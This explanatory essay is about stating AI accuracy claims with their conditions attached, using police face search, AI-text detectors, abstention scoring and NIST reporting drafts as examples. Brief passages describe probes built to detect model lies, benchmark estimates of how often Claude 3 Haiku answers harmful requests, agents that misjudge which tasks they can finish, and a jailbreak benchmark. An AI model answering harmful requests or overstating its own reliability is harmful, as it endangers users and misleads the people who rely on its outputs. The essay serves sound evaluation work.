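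For example, a seller citing the National Physical Laboratory's test of the UK police software could quote a TPIR of 99.8%, measured at a threshold of 0.70, beside an FPIR of 0.2%, measured at 0.85. Both figures are true, but no threshold in the test achieved both. At 0.70, the software returned a false match in about a third of non-mated searches.

The main drawback is that testers have to run searches for people who aren't in the database. These made up just over half of the laboratory's 7,427 searches. The rule also applies only to the test report. The laboratory published both rates, but the Home Office's summary gave only the rate for mated searches.

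### Naming the population in the claim

Clinical trial guidelines ask researchers to define their *estimand*, the exact quantity they are trying to estimate, before they choose how to estimate it. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, adapt this rule to machine learning. An evaluator states four things, shown here for the mushroom app:

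- the population, such as all photographs that users submit in a year;
- how the evaluator gets the data and handles problems with it, such as photographs on which two experts disagree;
- the metric, such as whether the app gives the right name;
- how the evaluator combines the results, such as by averaging over photographs or over species.

The last choice matters because an average over species gives a rare mushroom the same weight as a common one. Binette and Reiter want these four parts stated prominently, not in footnotes and caveats.

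In a test of how well two small language models follow formatting instructions, Llama 2 succeeded on 88% of the easy questions and 36% of the hard ones, and Mistral on 80% and 45%. If every question is either easy or hard, Llama 2 has the higher average when more than about 53% are easy, and Mistral does otherwise. A claim that one model is "better at following formats" is therefore incomplete unless it states the mix of easy and hard questions.

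In another example, Binette and Reiter tested two programs that group photographs by person, using 400 photographs of 40 people. They scored how well each program decided which pairs of photographs showed the same person. On all 400, the first program scored 0.87 and the second 0.73. But when they tested the programs on ten randomly chosen people, the second scored higher 66% of the time. With only ten people, there are far fewer strangers to confuse, so the small test had ten matching pairs for every 100 non-matching ones, compared with 2.3 in the full collection. As in a police search, a program that makes many false matches looks better when true matches are common.

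Binette and Reiter simplified their examples to show that rankings can reverse, so the percentages don't measure how often reversals happen in practice. Going through the four parts exposed the cause in each case, but they didn't test whether other evaluators would spot it. The practice also requires choosing a population, which is hard when the model is general-purpose.

### Holding out whole categories

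Developers usually test a system on items randomly withheld from training. Those items tend to resemble the training data, so the result is weak evidence of how the system will perform on new kinds of input. Developers can fix this by withholding a whole category, as in the tests that left out one type of internet traffic at a time.

Even a random sample can miss unusual cases that matter. Binette and Reiter compared two ways of predicting house prices in 20,640 small areas of California. The typical error was about $200,000 for a linear formula and $74,000 for a decision tree, which predicts by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. They then drew 2,000 areas at random, many times over, and compared the methods on each sample by *cross-validation*, which tests a method on items left out of its training data. The linear formula scored better 75.3% of the time. It did very badly in a few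 unusual areas, sometimes predicting prices of minus several million dollars, but most samples contained none of the worst of these areas.

Averaged over many samples, the cross-validation estimates were almost exactly right, because the occasional sample with an unusual area gave the linear formula an enormous error that offset the samples in which it looked good. But a developer has only one sample, which may not include an unusual area. Binette and Reiter suggest sampling from each kind of area separately, or reporting separate results for cities, suburbs and rural areas.

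There is good evidence that holding out categories exposes weaknesses. The lie-detecting probes that Al Zami and colleagues tested, for instance, did much worse on kinds of lie left out of their training. This method requires the developer to retrain the system once for each category. The released version is usually trained on all of them, so the result applies to a slightly different system. The result also depends on which categories the developer thought of, so a report should give the result for each one as well as the average.

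### Scoring abstention

An evaluator can let a system decline to answer and then report how often it was right, wrong or silent. This prevents readers from taking a forced-choice score as evidence that the system can recognize questions it can't answer. All three counts are necessary. A system that answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 48 right has an accuracy of 96% on the questions it answered, but it gave correct answers to only 48% of the full set.

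Some systems are bad at judging when to decline a task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic working as agents. Most of the agents couldn't distinguish the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. The comment recommends that evaluators record an agent's confidence and compare it with the agent's results.

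Such comparisons need an accurate answer key. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the Princeton researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer service benchmark, almost every agent's score for predicting failure improved.

Because the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, publishing all three counts also lets readers apply their own.

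### A table for several inside shares

If nobody knows how common outside inputs are in use, a report can show the results for several possible shares. This stops readers from assuming that the mix in the test matches the mix in use. Once a tester has measured the error rates, calculating these results takes only simple arithmetic.

Yu and colleagues illustrate a similar calculation with Claude 3 Haiku. They multiply the share of harmful requests it did not refuse on a benchmark by the frequency of such requests in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column in the table uses their formula.

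| Kind of request | Refused on the benchmark | Requests per million in WildChat | Expected answers per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | about 9,000 |

(The paper prints about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but these figures don't follow from its formula.)

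The model refused requests about violence least often, but it would answer about six times as many requests for sexual content as for violence because requests for sexual content are much more common. The calculation leaves out severity, and one answer about self-harm may do more damage than many about sexual content. It also depends on a service's users resembling those in WildChat. A developer who doubts that they do can repeat the calculation with different shares for each type of request.

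### Keeping the test data private

A system may do well on a public test because the questions were in its training data. In July 2026, NIST launched a program that keeps the test data from developers. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* explains that outside organizations can supply unpublished data and a task, and developers can volunteer their models for testing. The first tasks involve quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics, and events in videos.

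NIST launched the program with three tests and results from one model, according to its road map (NIST, 2026). Each published result will specify the dataset, task, model, metric, score and uncertainty. These details cover several parts of an estimand, but readers can't tell from a dataset's name what population the dataset represents.

Private test data prevent models from scoring high by memorizing answers, but the test is still a fixed pool of tasks. NIST warns that developers shouldn't expect similar results on new data and tasks. The pool isn't a random sample of useful work, because in the early phases NIST will choose data providers partly by how easily it can add their tests.

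If the questions are secret, outsiders can't inspect them for errors or judge how well they match a particular use. Recht and colleagues' results on ImageNet also suggest that familiarity with a public test may not be the main problem.

### Intended and excluded uses

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2019) proposed that developers publish a short document, called a *model card*, with each model. The card lists the model's intended and out-of-scope uses, along with test results for relevant groups and conditions. A card for Workado's AI-text detector could have stated that the model was trained only on research abstracts and was unsuitable for marketing copy.

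Developers often leave out this kind of information. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards on the Hugging Face website, found that the sections on limitations and evaluation were among those developers filled in least often. Most of the safety benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed have the same gap. A useful statement is specific. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the makers of a benchmark for *jailbreaks* (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) could state that it excludes attacks spread over several messages.

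NIST has drafted a standard for such documents. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, note that documentation takes staff time and money and can delay a release. Evaluation results that help a customer judge whether a model is suitable can also help someone misuse it. But industry representatives told NIST that a standard format would reduce the work of writing and reading these documents.

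The draft covers models and datasets but not complete systems, so it leaves out any separate filter that checks a model's output. That is a serious limit for open-set claims, because whether a product rejects an unfamiliar input may depend on such a filter or on a threshold that a customer sets. Two products could use the same model, with the same card, and have very different false positive rates.

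### Measuring the outside in real use

The most direct remedy is to check how many of a random sample of real inputs fall outside the reference set. Suppose the mushroom app's developers ask an expert to identify 400 randomly chosen user photographs. The expert finds that 240 show listed species. The app rejected 120 of the other 160. This suggests that about 60% of inputs show listed species and that the app rejects about 75% of the rest. If it still names 99% of listed mushrooms correctly, its overall accuracy is about 89%, with a margin of error of about three points. Before this check, the developers knew only that the overall accuracy was between 59.4% and 99.4%.

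The sample has to include photographs for which the app gave no name, because an expert who checked only the names it gave could not tell how many mushrooms it missed. The developers would also need to repeat the check as the users or the app changed.

Expert time and users' privacy limit how much an organization can check, and sometimes nobody can establish the right answer. Police, for example, may never learn who a suspect was. If they check only solved cases, they will probably overestimate how often suspects are in the database, because a successful search helps to solve the case.

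### What reporting standards require

NIST collected several of these practices in AI 800-2, a draft guide to running benchmarks on language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The guide is voluntary and mainly for technical staff.

Under NIST's draft best practices, evaluators should state what they want to measure and how they will use the results, then document whether a benchmark measures this directly or only measures something related. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft also calls for margins of error and warns against general claims that go beyond a benchmark's scope. The last of the draft's nine practices is to "report qualified claims". According to the Princeton University comment, evaluators should consider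 publishing results for individual questions as well as averages.

NIST doesn't seem to have finalized the draft. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) still linked to the January version. An incomplete list of NIST news about AI evaluation, with entries up to late November, doesn't mention a final version. On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a separate draft on measuring how much AI helps people do things, open for comment until February 2027. Another NIST report, AI 800-3, covers the statistics of benchmark and generalized accuracy.

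The International Network, a group of government bodies from ten members including the US, the UK and the EU, wrote its guide for independent evaluators. The network asks them to define what they are measuring beforehand and to acknowledge what they exclude. But the guide doesn't cover how to interpret the results, which is when a condition is often dropped. The guide notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluators to show *external validity*, meaning that results under test conditions carry over to real ones.

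Medicine has more detailed rules. TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or outcome. Researchers following it should describe the intended patients and users, who was eligible for the study, and any differences between the data used to develop and to evaluate the model. They should also explain how users should handle missing or poor-quality inputs.

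In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it would report what a test measures, how they ran it and how the results informed their decisions. This would make it easier to see whether a verdict such as "has not reached CB-2" follows from the tests. However, some details of these tests have to stay secret, so outsiders can't check everything.

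Publishing a checklist doesn't ensure that researchers follow it. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2022) checked 152 studies of medical machine learning models against the original 2015 TRIPOD checklist. The median study reported about 39% of the items that applied to it. The audit predates TRIPOD+AI. Following a checklist shows only that a study is well reported, and a well-reported study can still use an unsuitable group of patients.

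### Rewriting "our detector is 98% accurate"

Suppose a company advertises its AI-text detector as "98% accurate." The table gives a complete version of this claim, line by line.

| Line of the new claim | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| "In October 2026, we tested version 3 of our detector at its default threshold." | The figure applies to every version and setting. |
| "The test used 2,000 English news articles and essays of at least 300 words, half of them AI-written." | The figure applies to any text. |
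| "The AI-written texts came from the three models listed below." | The figure applies to every AI model. |
| "The detector flagged 970 of the 1,000 AI-written texts and 10 of the 1,000 human-written ones." | Both kinds of error are equally common. |
| "We left product reviews out of training. On these, it flagged 600 of 1,000 AI-written texts and 40 of 1,000 human-written ones." | The detector works equally well on new kinds of text. |
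| "If 100 of 1,000 news articles and essays are AI-written, about 97 of 106 flags will be right. If 10 are, about 10 of 20 will be." | A flag is always 98% certain to be right. |
| "The detector gives no verdict on texts of under 300 words." | A text without a flag must be human-written. |
| "An outside laboratory chose the test texts and kept them from us." | The company may have tuned the detector to the test. |
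| "Of 500 texts that customers submitted in September, 250 were news articles or essays, 100 were product reviews, 100 were too short and 50 were of other kinds." | Customers' texts are like those in the test. |
| "Do not use a flag as the only evidence against a student." | The detector is suitable for proving misconduct. |

The original 98% is correct, because the detector correctly judged 970 AI-written and 990 human-written texts out of 2,000. But we can use the longer version to estimate its overall accuracy on the 400 customer texts that were long enough. If the error rates stay the same, that accuracy would be between about 76% and 98%, so 98% is about the best these customers could expect. It would be lowest if AI wrote all of the texts and the detector got all 50 texts of other kinds wrong, and highest if people wrote all of them and it got those 50 right.

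### Will anyone read it?

The longer claim takes up ten lines, which is too much for an advertisement, and few customers would read it all. The company could shorten it to "Catches 97% of AI-written news articles and essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones; much less reliable on product reviews." This loses a lot of detail but keeps the condition next to the main figure. The full version can go on a linked page.

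How a report presents numbers also affects whether people understand them. In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 doctors how likely a patient with a positive test result was to have the disease. The doctors answered correctly 10% of the time when given probabilities, and 46% of the time when given counts of people. This is a good reason to write "97 of 106 flags", as in the table. But even with counts, the doctors were wrong more than half the time. The effect may also differ for AI accuracy claims, since the experiment concerned medical tests.

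The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) objects that NIST's advice on qualified claims is written for technical readers, although insurers and regulators also rely on test results. They may need to know what a result means for a decision. The Princeton University comment suggests qualifying results by whether a person will check the system's work. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be useful to someone who reviews its output but unsuitable for working alone.

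Testing some inputs from outside the reference set narrows the range of possible results, as it did for the mushroom app, and testing a sample of real inputs narrows it further. No test can cover everything outside the set, and adding more categories can give a false sense of completeness. Neither test can predict what an attacker will try next year, so the range has to stay wide for security and misuse.

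The hardest objection to answer is that a careful report can't control what people write about it later. In the Workado case, the FTC's press release left out a condition that was in the agency's own complaint. Research on health news suggests that the first public summary matters a great deal. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the original studies and the resulting news stories. When a press release presented a finding in animals as if it applied to people, 86% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% when the press release didn't.

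The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that the press releases caused the difference. Some findings may be more tempting to exaggerate. Still, it suggests that testers should write the press release as carefully as the technical report, and keep the condition in the same sentence as the number.

The law can help when a company repeats an accuracy figure for a product it sells. The FTC's order requires Workado to have adequate evidence each time it repeats a claim about its detectors. Most journalists and customers who repeat an accuracy figure have no such duty.
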